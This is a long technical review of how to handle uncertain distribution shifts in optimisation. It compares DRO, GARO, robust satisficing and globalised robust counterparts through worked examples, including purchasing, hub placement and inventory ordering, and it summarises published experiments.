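Ordinary regret, an older idea from decision theory, compares a decision with the best one for the distribution that occurs. It therefore counts gains the firm misses when conditions improve, as well as losses when they worsen.

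Suppose the contract price falls to 0.9 per unit, while the average market cost is still 1. The contract is now cheaper both on the data and in the worst case at every budget, so a firm that ignored shifts would use only the contract. With a budget of 1, however, the mean market cost could be anywhere from 0 to 2. To minimise its largest ordinary regret, the firm would buy 45% on the market, in case the mean market cost falls to 0. Its expected cost would then be 0.945 if nothing changes and 1.395 if the mean market cost reaches 2, compared with 0.9 if it used only the contract.

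Kurtz and van Parys find the same problem when placing a hub to serve customers, where the loss is the squared distance between hub and customer. If the distribution of customers is known, the best hub is at their mean location. A hub's ordinary regret is its squared distance from that mean, so the largest regret is smallest when the hub is at the centre of all the means possible within the budget. If customers can live anywhere, this centre is the nominal mean, and the hub has no extra protection. In Kurtz and van Parys's example, customers can appear only at certain points on a map, and the centre has more adversarial regret than the nominal mean at every size of shift.

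With a constant rate, GARO minimises the largest adversarial regret across all sizes of shift. The hub it finds has a regret of at most about 0.046 at every size, and DRO would not choose this location at any radius. By Kurtz and van Parys's own account, the nominal hub has no regret at r = 0 and the DRO hub for a radius of 1 has none at r = 1, so their statement that the GARO hub has less regret than every alternative they consider across the entire range cannot be right.

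A simpler case shows the size of the benefit. Suppose all current customers live at one end of a road of length 1, and future customers could live anywhere along it. With the hub next to the current customers, the largest adversarial regret is 0.75. DRO with any radius of at least 0.5 puts the hub at the midpoint, which reduces the largest regret to 0.25. GARO puts it 3/8 of the way from the current customers to the other end, which reduces the largest regret to 0.14. Doubling the length of the road would quadruple all three figures.

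### The range and the rate function

GARO requires the analyst to choose a range and a rate function instead of a single shift budget. If the firm's range runs from 0 to an upper limit M of at least 1, the constant rate gives a market share of 1/M and a largest regret of 1 − 1/M. The answer also depends on how quickly the acceptable regret grows.

| Rate function φ(r) | Market share, M = 3 | Market share, M = 10 | Market share, no upper limit |
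|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 + r | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| (1 + r)² | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The last two rows use the rates (1 + r)^q, which Kurtz and van Parys suggest for problems with unlimited outcomes. If the road in the hub example had no end, no constant bound could hold, and a relative bound would be meaningless because every hub's worst-case loss would be infinite under any positive budget. A rate that grows fast enough gives a usable guarantee that is tight for small shifts and loose for large ones.

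The growing rates remove the need for an upper limit, but they require the firm to choose another size. With φ(r) = 1 + r, the acceptable regret doubles at a shift of 1, and how large that shift is depends on the units. If the table's costs are in euros and the firm converts them to cents, the same formula with no upper limit raises the market share from 0.50 to 0.99. To avoid this, the firm would have to write the rate as 1 + r/s and choose s, the size of shift at which it would accept twice as much regret.

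Choosing a range is easier than choosing one size when something outside the model limits the shift, such as a legal cap on the market price. It is also easier when a prediction is usually accurate but the only proven limit on its error is very large, which Kurtz and van Parys consider typical of modern machine learning. The analyst can then use the typical error as the lower end of the range and the proven limit as the upper end. DRO would have to use one or the other as its budget, which would then be too small or too large.

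Disagreements about the range may also matter less than disagreements about a DRO budget. Raising M from 3 to 4 lowers the share the firm buys on the market from 0.33 to 0.25, whereas under DRO that share drops from 1 to 0 as the budget passes 1. But if nobody can name a credible limit, a very wide range is not a safe default, because at M = 100 with a constant rate, the firm buys 1% on the market, almost the same as under DRO with any budget above 1.

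The bound c measures how much the firm loses by not knowing the size of the shift. At M = 3 it is 0.67, only a third lower than the largest regret from buying everything under contract. Kurtz and van Parys do not guarantee that c will be small, and a large c means that no single decision does well across the whole range of sizes.

### A case where the price is modest

In one setting, they prove that the relative bound is at most 1, so the decision's worst-case loss is at most twice the minimum. The result recovers a statistical estimation method that Oleg Lepskii published in 1993.

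Suppose an analyst is estimating an average from data that contain an unknown share of corrupted records. For each upper limit the analyst might assume on that share, the analyst can compute an estimate with an error margin. If at most 1% of records are corrupted, the estimate is 10 ± 1. If at most 5% are, it is 12 ± 2, and if at most 20% are, it is 13 ± 5.

An interval that is valid for a higher share of corruption is also valid if the true share is lower. At 1% corruption, the average must therefore lie in all three intervals, so it is between 10 and 11. At 5% it must lie between 10 and 14, and at 20% between 8 and 18. An analyst who knew the share would choose the midpoint of the matching range, and the largest possible error would be 0.5 at 1%, 2 at 5% and 5 at 20%.

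GARO chooses 10.8 with the relative rate. Its largest possible errors are 0.8, 3.2 and 7.2, at most 60% above what the analyst could have achieved knowing the share. The guarantee holds with high probability if the intervals are valid and the analyst widens them slightly to allow for using several at once, but few forecasts of a future shift come with such intervals.

### Buying 50 items at uncertain prices

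Kurtz and van Parys's main experiments use a purchasing problem called the minimum knapsack problem. A buyer who doesn't yet know the prices chooses quantities of 50 items to reach a required total weight as cheaply as possible. Kurtz and van Parys combined five sets of item weights with five price datasets of 5,000 price vectors each. They used 80% of the vectors to make decisions and the rest to test those decisions.

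Here r is the squared distance of a price vector from the average one, adjusted for the variance and correlation of prices. They solved the problem on a grid of 100 values of r, from 0 to the value that covers 99% of the training data. They compared GARO with robust optimisation at fixed radii, ordinary regret and robust satisficing. They prove that robust satisficing often gives the same decision as robust optimisation at some radius.

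With normally distributed prices, the fixed radii that best balanced average and worst-case cost were so small that their uncertainty sets contained none of the training data. With 50 prices, a typical price vector's squared distance from the average is about 50, and almost none lie close to it. The decisions worked well on the test data, but their formal guarantees covered none of it. For nearly all the rate functions, GARO's guarantee was tighter than the other methods' throughout the region of the test data.

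GARO also gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost on these data when q was at least 0.5. In a variant where expensive items had stable prices and cheap ones had volatile prices, its worst-case cost was close to the lowest, and when q was at least 1, its average cost was lower than when planning only for average prices.

The choice of q mattered more when prices had heavy tails. With q = 0, GARO had nearly the lowest worst-case cost. With q of at least 1, it had one of the lowest average costs but a higher worst-case cost than most of the other methods. A larger q allows much more regret under large shifts. At a squared distance of 50, the allowed regret is about seven times its value at zero when q = 0.5, and about 2,600 times when q = 2. The buyer still has to decide how to trade average cost against extreme cost, as when choosing a shift budget.

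GARO took about six seconds on the normal data, compared with about one second or less for the other methods. The test prices came from the same distribution as the training prices, so the experiments test how well the methods cope with ordinary price variation, not with a change in the distribution.

### Guarantees that weaken outside a core set

An earlier approach also covers shifts of every size, but guarantees full performance only for small ones. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, give the example of a communication network. Building one that handles a rare surge in traffic as quickly as everyday traffic would cost too much, but losing the extra traffic would also be bad. They therefore require normal service within a normal range of traffic, and limit the deterioration outside it to a fixed multiple of the distance from that range. Ben-Tal,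 Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, extend this approach, called the globalised robust counterpart, to nonlinear constraints.

*Globalized Distributionally Robust Counterpart* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2021) applies the globalized robust counterpart to distributions. When the core set is a Wasserstein ball of radius r₀, the worst-case loss must stay within the tolerance τ for shifts up to r₀, and within τ + k(r − r₀) for a larger shift of size r. At r₀ = 0 this is robust satisficing. If k is unlimited, only shifts within the core are constrained, as in DRO.

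Suppose the firm wants its tolerance of 1.2 to hold for shifts up to 0.1 and then minimises k. Its market share rises from 0.80 to 0.89, because it needs a lower average cost before the shift to stay within the tolerance after it. Its worst-case cost at r = 3 also rises, from 3.60 to 3.78. Liu and colleagues find the same trade-off in their own example, where a larger core set prevents small overruns but makes the largest ones worse.

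The analyst still has to choose the size of the core set. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (Li and Xing, 2022) bases this size on the data, which works best when past records are a good guide to normal conditions.

### Showing the whole curve

An analyst can also show decision-makers the worst-case loss of each option at every r instead of choosing one size. For the firm, the lines for all market shares cross at r = 1, so its managers only need to judge whether the mean market cost is likely to rise by more than 1.

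The method in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) can generate a range of options for such a comparison. It gives the average loss on the data a weight of 1 − θ and the worst-case loss a weight of θ, and varies θ from 0 to 1. In many problems, the decisions change gradually from optimistic to cautious as θ increases. In the firm's problem, however, a weight of θ on a budget of r has the same effect as a budget of θr, so the decision still switches from one extreme to the other.

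Safety engineers similarly use exceedance curves, which show the probability that harm will exceed each possible level. Kurtz and van Parys cite a 2011 NASA guide to risk assessment that promotes such curves over a single probability level. The curve W(x, r) relates expected cost to the size of the shift instead of to a probability. If the firm knew that the shift would exceed 0.5 in at most one year in ten and 2 in at most one year in fifty, it could convert W(x, r) into an exceedance curve. With a market share of 1/3, its expected cost would then exceed 1.83 in at most one year in ten and 2.33 in at most one year in fifty.

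Without those probabilities, managers must judge for themselves which part of the curve matters. They can do this for three or four options, but a computer searching thousands of possible decisions needs a rule for ranking the curves.

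## Whether a tolerance removes the choice or restates it

Managers can choose a shift budget and read the worst-case loss from the curve W(r), or choose a tolerance for loss and read the corresponding size of shift from the same curve. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, present a target as "removing the need to specify an ambiguity set". Kurtz and van Parys, by contrast, argue that satisficing models are usually "robust formulations in disguise". Which description fits better depends on whether the analyst is scoring an existing system or searching for a new decision.

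### Scoring one system

If a shift of size r can raise the expected loss to τ, then W(r), the worst expected loss within r of P, is at least τ. Conversely, if W(r) is at least τ, the worst distribution within r breaches the tolerance, so the stability I(τ) is at most r. Where W is continuous and increasing, I is therefore its inverse, and an analyst who has either curve for a system can derive the other. For the exponential loss with mean 1, for example, W(0.307) = 2 and I(2) = 0.307.

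W usually meets both conditions. Mixing the worst distributions at two budgets in equal parts gives a distribution whose expected loss is the average of theirs and whose distance from P, under either KL or Wasserstein, is at most the average of their distances. W is therefore concave, as Kurtz and van Parys show in a more general setting. If W is finite, concavity means that it has no jumps at positive budgets and that it stays flat once it stops rising.

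The exceptions are tolerances below the average loss or above the highest loss that any shift can produce, and loss distributions such as the Pareto, for which neither measure is useful under KL.

Ma, Lu and Long use the same inverse for a seller who does not know how much buyers are willing to pay. Each size of shift corresponds to one level of guaranteed revenue, so they calculate with the revenue instead of the size. If the seller's best guess is that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price under that guess is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. Their formula implies that a Wasserstein shift of 0.031 lowers the most the seller can guarantee to 0.20, and a shift of 0.181 lowers it to 0.10.

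### Comparing systems whose curves cross

Stating a tolerance does not settle the earlier choice between system A, which loses 10 with probability 0.1, and system B, which always loses 2. With no shift, A meets a tolerance of 1.5 and B does not. At a tolerance of 3, A fails once the tail fraction α falls to 1/3, and B never fails. The ranking changes at a tolerance of 2. Both systems have a CVaR of 2 at α = 1/2, which is also where their ranking by CVaR changes.

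If one system's curve lies below the other's everywhere, that system does better at every budget and every tolerance. If the curves cross, the ranking changes at the crossing, whether the analyst starts from a budget or a tolerance. For example, under KL, the curve for the exponential loss crosses the curve for a normal loss with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1 at a budget of about 0.28 and a loss of about 1.95.

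| | Exponential loss | Normal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss at a budget of 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Worst-case loss at a budget of 1 | 3.15 | 2.61 |
| Stability at a tolerance of 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stability at a tolerance of 3 | 0.90 | 1.62 |

The analyst has to say which side of the crossing matters. With a shift budget, this means predicting whether the environment will shift by more than 0.28, whereas with a tolerance it means deciding whether the firm can accept a limit above 1.95.

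The answers can lead to different choices of system. A firm that can tolerate a loss of 3 would choose the normal loss, because it takes a larger shift to push it over that limit. If the shift turns out to be only 0.1, the exponential loss has the lower worst case, although both stay well within the limit. A tolerance therefore suits a firm whose main danger is exceeding the limit. If every unit of loss matters, the firm should also consider the likely size of the shift.

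### From a DRO decision to a tolerance and back

When the analyst is choosing a decision, the relation between tolerance and budget depends on what the computer optimises given the tolerance. Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* that analysts can rewrite classical robust problems as a search for the largest uncertainty set that meets a target. For the firm that splits its purchase between a market and a contract, the solution at a tolerance of 1.2 is to buy everything from the market, which withstands a shift of up to 0.2. DRO with a budget of 0.2 gives the same solution, so here the tolerance is the budget in other units.

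Robust satisficing minimises the fragility k, the slope of the line that limits losses above the tolerance. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, match its tolerance to a DRO budget in Wasserstein problems. DRO with budget r is the same as choosing a decision, a τ and a k that minimise τ + kr, while keeping the worst-case loss at every shift of size s at or below τ + ks. Suppose the solution has τ = τ*. If the analyst fixes the tolerance at τ* and minimises k, no smaller k is possible, because it would also have lowered τ* + kr. The DRO decision is therefore a satisficing decision at tolerance τ*, which proves one direction of the match. Wang and colleagues also show that a budget of zero matches a tolerance equal to the lowest average loss on the data.

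The other direction needs more assumptions. Kurtz and van Parys prove that at least one satisficing decision also solves the DRO problem at some radius if:

- the possible decisions form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the loss is continuous and convex in the decision;
- the possible distributions form a compact convex set, with a further technical condition that analysts must check separately when there are infinitely many outcomes;
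- the distance from P is convex and has no sudden upward jumps in the limit;
- the tolerance is at least the lowest average loss, and at most the lowest loss that a decision can guarantee under every possible distribution.

For a decision x, fragility is the largest value of (W(x, r) − τ)/r over all r above zero, and satisficing minimises it. Because the problem is convex, there are weights on the radii for which the best decision also minimises the weighted average of these ratios. Only radii where that decision's curve W(x, r) touches the line τ + kr, with k its fragility, can have weight. A strictly concave curve that never rises above a line can touch it only once, so all the weight falls on a single radius r′. The decision therefore minimises (W(x, r′) − τ)/r′. Since τ and r′ are fixed, it also minimises W(x, r′), which is the DRO problem at radius r′.

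If the curve has straight stretches, it may touch the line at many points. In that case, Kurtz and van Parys subtract a small strictly convex function of the uncertain quantity from the loss, apply the argument above and let the extra term shrink to zero. The limiting decision solves both problems.

There may be several satisficing decisions, and the theorem covers only one. In one of their examples, the loss is (x − 1)² + p, where p is an uncertain cost with a predicted value of zero. DRO chooses x = 1 at every radius. At a tolerance of 0.25, every x between 0.5 and 1.5 has the same fragility, so software could return x = 0.5, whose loss is 0.25 higher than that of x = 1 whatever p turns out to be. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the tied decision with the lowest average loss.

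### What the matched numbers look like

In their example of placing a hub near customers, Kurtz and van Parys set the tolerance 4% above the lowest average loss. At that tolerance, the satisficing hub is the same as the DRO hub for a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. They derive this from a stricter result that requires the loss to be strictly concave in the uncertain quantity. An expected loss is linear in the distribution, so it does not meet this requirement, but the weaker theorem is enough because only one hub location minimises fragility.

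A tolerance of 4% sounds small, and the figure gives little idea of how much protection it provides. On this map, the DRO hub moves from the average customer location towards the centre of the possible locations as the radius grows, and it stops moving by a radius of 0.25. A 4% tolerance therefore corresponds to at least two-fifths of the largest radius that changes the hub's location.

Ma, Lu and Long also find a condition under which a target and a radius lead to the same pricing scheme. Their formulas imply that, for the seller with evenly spread valuations, a revenue target of 0.20 matches a radius of 0.135, and a target of 0.10 matches a radius of 0.458. A shift of 0.5 would make the product worthless to every buyer. A seller who sets the target at 0.10, which is 40% of the highest possible revenue, is therefore using the pricing scheme that DRO would recommend to protect against an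 almost complete collapse in demand. Many sellers would find that target reasonable even though they would consider a radius of 0.458 absurd.

### When satisficing finds something else

Without convexity, the match can fail. Kurtz and van Parys give an example with three options, whose worst-case losses at a shift of size r are:

| Option | Worst-case loss | Fragility at a tolerance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
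| 1 | 2r | 2 |
| 2 | 1 + r | Exceeds the tolerance without a shift |
| 3 | 0.5 + 1.77r | 1.77 |

Satisficing selects option 3, but DRO never does, because option 1 has the lowest worst-case loss for shifts up to 1 and option 2 has the lowest for larger shifts.

Suppose the planner could split the decision evenly between options 1 and 2. The worst-case loss would then be 0.5 + 1.12r, lower than option 3's at every positive shift. Satisficing would choose this split over option 3, and DRO would choose it too, at a radius of about 0.75. The methods therefore differ here because the planner must choose one whole option. Such choices are common, for example when a company selects a supplier, a warehouse site or one of several trained models.

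The firm's purchase satisfies the convexity conditions, but DRO switches from one extreme share to the other at a budget of 1, which makes the match less useful.

| DRO budget | Market share | Matching tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Any | Any from 1 to 2 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every satisficing decision here is also a DRO decision, as expected from the theorem, so using a tolerance adds no new decisions. But a tolerance lets an analyst select a share of 0.8, which adjusting the budget cannot guarantee. A tolerance of 1.2 gives only that share, whereas at r = 1 the software could return any share.

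### The largest possible shift still matters

So far the market cost has had no upper limit. Suppose a regulator caps it, so that the average can rise by at most M. At a tolerance of 1.2, the firm still buys a share of 0.8 on the market if M is above 1. If M is below 1, it buys everything on the market. For example, when M is 0.5, the cost of buying everything on the market reaches 1.5 at the largest shift, so the fragility is (1.5 − 1.2)/0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a share of 0.8.

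The answer changes at a maximum shift of 1, the same point at which DRO switches between the market and the contract. The firm avoids choosing a budget but still has to decide whether a shift above 1 is possible. If it sets no limit, it treats very large shifts as possible, and they determine the result.

The same thing happens with the three options. If no shift can exceed 2, option 1's fragility falls to 1.75, because its worst-case loss at a shift of 2 is 4, which is 3.5 above the tolerance. Option 3's fragility hardly changes, so satisficing switches to option 1. Satisficing selects option 3 only if the planner allows for shifts larger than about 2.2.

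A limit on which shifts are possible is often easier to justify than a budget, especially when physics or law sets it. Without such a limit, an analyst who has avoided choosing a budget may still have to decide how large the largest conceivable shift is.

### No fixed exchange rate

The analyst can do the matching that Wang and colleagues describe only after solving the problem. Li and colleagues contrast this with setting the budget and the tolerance in advance, from the same information about a shift. An analyst who knows only the size of the shift uses that size as the DRO budget. The analyst then sets the satisficing tolerance to the worst-case loss that a decision made without protection would suffer under a shift of that size.

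This restates the budget as a tolerance but leads to a different decision. If the firm expects a shift of 0.5, its ordinary decision is to buy everything on the market, at a worst-case cost of 1.5. With a tolerance of 1.5, the firm buys half on the market under satisficing, whereas under DRO with a budget of 0.5 it buys everything there.

Li and colleagues compare the two conversions in a problem where ten stores order stock before they know demand. Here they know the direction of the shift, so they set the tolerance to the ordinary decision's expected loss under the anticipated shift. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit. When advance orders cost 5, the tolerance needed to reproduce the DRO decision rises steeply with the radius and then levels off. For most sizes of shift, it is well above the tolerance set in advance. When advance orders cost 20, it is usually below the tolerance set in advance.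 A conversion table made for one advance-order cost would therefore be wrong for another, even with the same stores and demand.

### Whether people judge losses better than distances

A tolerance and a budget often lead to the same curve or decision, so the mathematics alone is not enough reason to prefer tolerances. Defenders of tolerances argue that people can judge losses more easily than distances.

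Researchers who use budgets give this argument some support. Ma and colleagues, who translated a KL radius into a limit on the chance of a large loss, judged that the usual link between a radius and a confidence level relies on an assumption too strong for real financial data. The assumption is that the true distribution belongs to the same parametric family as the nominal one, for example that both are normal.

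Another practical advantage of tolerances is that an analyst can calculate their useful range from the loss and the possible outcomes. The firm's useful tolerances run from 1, its lowest average cost, to 2, the cost of buying everything under contract, so the analyst can immediately rule out 0.9 as impossible. With DRO, the analyst can choose any positive radius, including one so large that the data no longer affect the decision.

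Analysts can compare systems under a tolerance without deciding what size of shift is plausible. If two systems face the same tolerance, the one with the higher stability is preferable by that measure, even if no one knows what a stability of 0.2 means. Defenders can cite this in favor of tolerances, but comparisons at a fixed budget are just as simple. An analyst who sets r = 0.2 can rank two worst-case losses without knowing what loss would be acceptable.

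Even with a tolerance set, the analyst also has to choose a distance, and that choice can determine which system is more stable. At a tolerance of 3, system B is more stable than system A when the analyst limits how much more likely any outcome can become. But under a Wasserstein distance on the losses, with no cap on their size, A is more stable because it fails at a shift of 2, while B fails at a shift of 1.

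Deciding whether to deploy a system at all is even harder. In the 2022 version of the queueing experiment by Namkoong and colleagues, the most stable policy had a stability of 0.236. For a normally distributed loss, that would be a rise in the mean of 0.69 standard deviations. By the detection-error rule, a statistician would need about 14 records to notice it with a 10% chance of error. These translations make the number easier to picture, but they don't show how often shifts of that size occur. To find out, the analyst would have to measure past shifts or ask people who know the environment, which is also how analysts set a budget.

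The analyst's task is easier when stability is far outside the range of past shifts. If past shifts were all below 0.01, a stability of 0.236 looks comfortable even to someone who could not name a precise budget. But the same value falls within a range of past shifts from 0.1 to 0.4, so the analyst would still have to decide how large a shift to plan for.

A tolerance that is easy to choose may also be less precise than it seems. For an exponential loss with mean 1, raising the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the allowed KL shift almost fourfold, from 0.0047 to 0.0177, though a manager might regard the two limits as almost the same. The firm's market purchase is less sensitive, since the same change in tolerance only lowers the market share from 0.9 to 0.8.

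Experiments could test the claim about human judgement, but Kurtz and van Parys, Li and colleagues, and Ma, Lu and Long test their methods with calculations and simulated decisions and don't ask managers for either number. Researchers could ask the same planners for a tolerance and a budget on separate occasions and check how much their answers vary. They could also show the planners the decision each number leads to, because a planner who confidently states a 40% revenue target may withdraw it on learning the size of shift it implies.

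## How the approaches perform when a shift occurs

A low worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a low loss in the environment that occurs. Li and colleagues judge a decision after a shift by its excess loss, which is its expected loss in the target environment minus the lowest expected loss that any decision could have achieved there. An analyst who knew the target distribution in advance would have zero excess loss. The subtraction matters because some environments raise the loss of every decision. If the market and contract prices both double, the firm pays more whatever it chose, and a different shift budget wouldn't have prevented the increase.

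### Upper limits on the excess loss

Li and colleagues prove upper limits on the excess loss of ordinary training and robust satisficing, as well as the earlier one for DRO. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between the source and the target, and let L be the most that any decision's loss can change when the outcome moves by one unit. The parts of the limit that differ between methods are:

- Ordinary training: L × d.
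- DRO with budget r: L × (d − r), or zero if r is at least d, plus a penalty equal to the extra loss that the source's best decision suffers in the worst case.
- Robust satisficing with tolerance τ: k × d, plus a penalty equal to the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average loss on the data.

DRO therefore counts less of the distance, and satisficing multiplies the distance by the fragility k instead of the larger L. All three limits also include the lowest expected loss at the source minus the lowest at the target, and a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

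Suppose the firm that splits its purchase between a market and a contract has plenty of data, the market cost can never exceed 10, and the mean market cost rises by 3. L is 1, because a firm that buys everything on the market pays 1 more for each unit increase in the market cost. The lowest expected cost rises from 1 to 2, which lowers every limit by 1.

| Method | Market share | Distance term | Penalty | Limit on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
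|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DRO, r = 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DRO, r = 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Satisficing, τ = 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Satisficing, τ = 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The limit for DRO is the same as for ordinary training at both budgets, even though a budget of 2 leads the firm to the best possible decision. This is because the proof uses only the fact that the DRO decision's worst-case loss is no higher than that of the source's best decision. The source's best decision also meets this condition, so with unlimited data the DRO limit applies to ordinary training too and can't show that DRO does better. Both satisficing limits in the table are below ordinary training's actual excess loss of 2, so they do show that satisficing does better.

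The sampling error is small only with a lot of data. One of its terms in the satisficing limit is 48 × L × (the width of the range of outcomes) / √n. For the firm with 10,000 records, that term alone is 4.8, which is more than the excess loss of any method in the table. The limits are therefore more useful for comparing how the methods respond to a shift than for predicting a loss.

### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

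Li and colleagues compare these limits for an analyst who sets r and τ in advance by their earlier conversion rules.

Suppose the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. If the analyst uses that size as the budget, the ambiguity set includes the target, so DRO's distance term is zero. Satisficing still has a distance term of k × d. The two penalties are equal apart from sampling error, so DRO's limit is lower.

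Now suppose the analyst knows the direction, such as rising demand, but has to guess the size. The tolerance then reflects only the guessed target, while DRO prepares for the worst distribution at the same distance, whatever its direction. Apart from sampling error, its penalty is at least as large as that of satisficing. Satisficing also has the smaller distance term if

guessed size / actual size ≤ 1 − k/L.

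If k is half of L, this means the shift must be at least twice as large as the guess. If the guess is at least as large as the actual shift, DRO's distance term is zero but its penalty may be large, and either method can have the lower limit.

When the known direction is also the worst one for the ordinary decision, however, the penalties are about equal, and DRO has the lower limit unless the guess is far too small. The firm is in this position because a rise in the market cost is the worst shift it can face.

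| Guessed rise | Actual rise | Market share, DRO | Market share, satisficing | Excess loss, DRO | Excess loss, satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the guess is 0.5, satisficing does better once the actual rise exceeds 1, as the formula implies. If the guess is right or slightly too high, satisficing gives the firm protection it doesn't need.

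In general, these results compare upper limits on loss, so the method with the lower limit can still have the higher loss. Li and colleagues therefore also simulated the two settings.

### Ordering two products before a shift

A seller orders two products before knowing demand. Each has normally distributed demand with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The seller can stock at most 105 units in total.

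With an ordinary Wasserstein ball, DRO would choose the same order as ordinary training at every budget. Once demand exceeds the order, each extra unit of demand costs the same 3 or 5 however much the seller has ordered. Because demand has no upper limit, the worst case adds the same amount to the cost of every order. Li and colleagues avoid this by allowing only shifts in the two means, so the set contains normal distributions with the original spread.

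When the seller knew only the size of the shift, the experiment used 500 random directions for each size. DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. It also improved on ordinary training in many directions, and its gains grew with the shift. Satisficing did worse than ordinary training overall and got worse as the shift grew.

DRO gained because it ordered more of product 2, whose shortages cost more. This helps when demand for product 2 rises but hurts when demand for product 1 rises. The ordinary order is about 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2, and the alternative moves stock towards product 2. The following losses, calculated from the costs above, show how much the direction of the demand shift matters.

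| Change in mean demand | Loss, ordinary order | Loss, order of 40 and 65 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 45 |
| Product 2 rises by 16 | 73 | 37 |
| Product 1 rises by 16 | 47 | 93 |

Both shifts have a size of 16, so even a seller who knows the size exactly can't tell from it whether preparing for product 2 would halve the loss or double it.

For the setting where the shift's direction is known, Li and colleagues fixed the actual size at 16 and tried guesses from one third to four times that size. They drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for product 2 and 50 in which it rose mainly for product 1.

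When demand for product 2 rose and the guessed shift was far too small, DRO and satisficing could both improve on ordinary training, and satisficing could do better than DRO. When the guess was too large, DRO did better than satisficing, although its losses rose at the largest guesses. When demand for product 1 rose, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased, while DRO performed about as well as ordinary training at small guesses and worse at large ones.

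Satisficing performs poorly partly because of the rule for setting its tolerance. If the seller correctly expects demand for product 2 to rise by 16, the rule sets the tolerance at the ordinary order's loss after that shift, about 73. This is 13 times the lowest average loss on the original data, so satisficing may produce an order that does very badly if demand doesn't change as expected. Few managers would set a tolerance that high, and a margin of 20% would have led to a much less extreme order. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against satisficing in general.

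### Stocking ten stores as demand rises

The lot-sizing study by Li and colleagues tests the same rules on a larger problem. Ten stores each have room for 40 units and an average demand of 20, with a standard deviation of about 7. After seeing demand, the company can move stock between stores or place emergency orders at a cost of 30 per unit.

Mean demand then rises in a known direction by a distance of 4, measured across all ten stores together. If the rise is spread evenly, each store's demand increases by 1.3 units, or 6%. The company guesses the distance, sets the budget or tolerance from the guess, and orders stock. Li and colleagues tested each order on 1,000 draws of the new demand, with advance orders costing 5, 10 or 20 per unit.

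When the guess was too small, both robust methods generally had lower average costs than ordinary training, which ordered too little. With a guess far below 4, satisficing had a lower cost than DRO. The theory allows for this advantage, which occurred in a problem where the analyst could plausibly know the direction.

When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At a price of 5, DRO quickly built up so much stock that almost nothing was spent on emergency orders and transfers. Larger guesses then added protection but no further savings, and DRO cost much more than satisficing or ordinary training. At a price of 20, DRO ordered less, while satisficing kept adding stock roughly in proportion to the guess. DRO could then cost less than satisficing, and satisficing could do worse than ordinary training.

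Satisficing had a lower 95th percentile of cost than DRO for most guesses at all three prices. A company that worries mainly about unusually expensive days might therefore prefer satisficing even where DRO is cheaper on average. The theoretical limits apply to average losses, so they don't predict this result.

### How precisely the analyst has to choose

A method is easier to use if a slightly wrong setting does little harm. Li, Xu and Zhan tested how much harm a wrong setting does in 2024, using a linear model that predicts an outcome from two features. The true coefficients were 2 and −1 at the source, and 1.8 and −0.9 at the target.

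The DRO radius again acts as a penalty on large coefficients, while satisficing selects the smallest coefficients whose average error stays within the tolerance. The two methods can produce the same models, and their lowest errors at the target were similar. DRO did best with a radius of about 0.215, and satisficing did best with a tolerance about 28.5% above the lowest average error on the data.

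DRO and satisficing differed when the setting was slightly wrong. Within 15% of the best setting, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for DRO but only to 0.125 for satisficing. The experiment's design implies that ordinary training with unlimited data would have an error of about 0.128, and no model could get below 0.1. A small mistake in the radius could therefore raise the error far more than DRO could lower it, while the same percentage mistake in the margin still left satisficing slightly better than ordinary training.

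A given percentage change in the margin altered the model less than the same percentage change in the radius, which is an argument for tolerances as a practical control. But analysts may not make equally large percentage mistakes in both numbers. An analyst might know a radius to within 15% from past shifts but have no better reason to choose a margin of 28.5% than one of 10%.

The shift also suited both methods. Li, Xu and Zhan say they chose it because DRO and satisficing tend to produce smaller, smoother coefficients, and the target coefficients were 10% smaller. If a robust model had shrunk both coefficients by 10%, its error at this target would be 0.10, compared with 0.128 for ordinary training. If the target coefficients had instead grown by 10%, the robust model's error would be 0.21, and ordinary training's would still be 0.128.

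### Tests on shifts that really happened

Simulations let researchers choose the shift, so tests on data from different places or years are stronger evidence. WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2021, includes wheat photographs from different countries and comments that mention different demographic groups. In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew attention to a problem with how such tests are run, which Yu and colleagues describe as unfair comparison through "oracle model selection". If a researcher uses target data to choose the radius, the test shows what DRO could achieve with that information. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that analysts often lack it.

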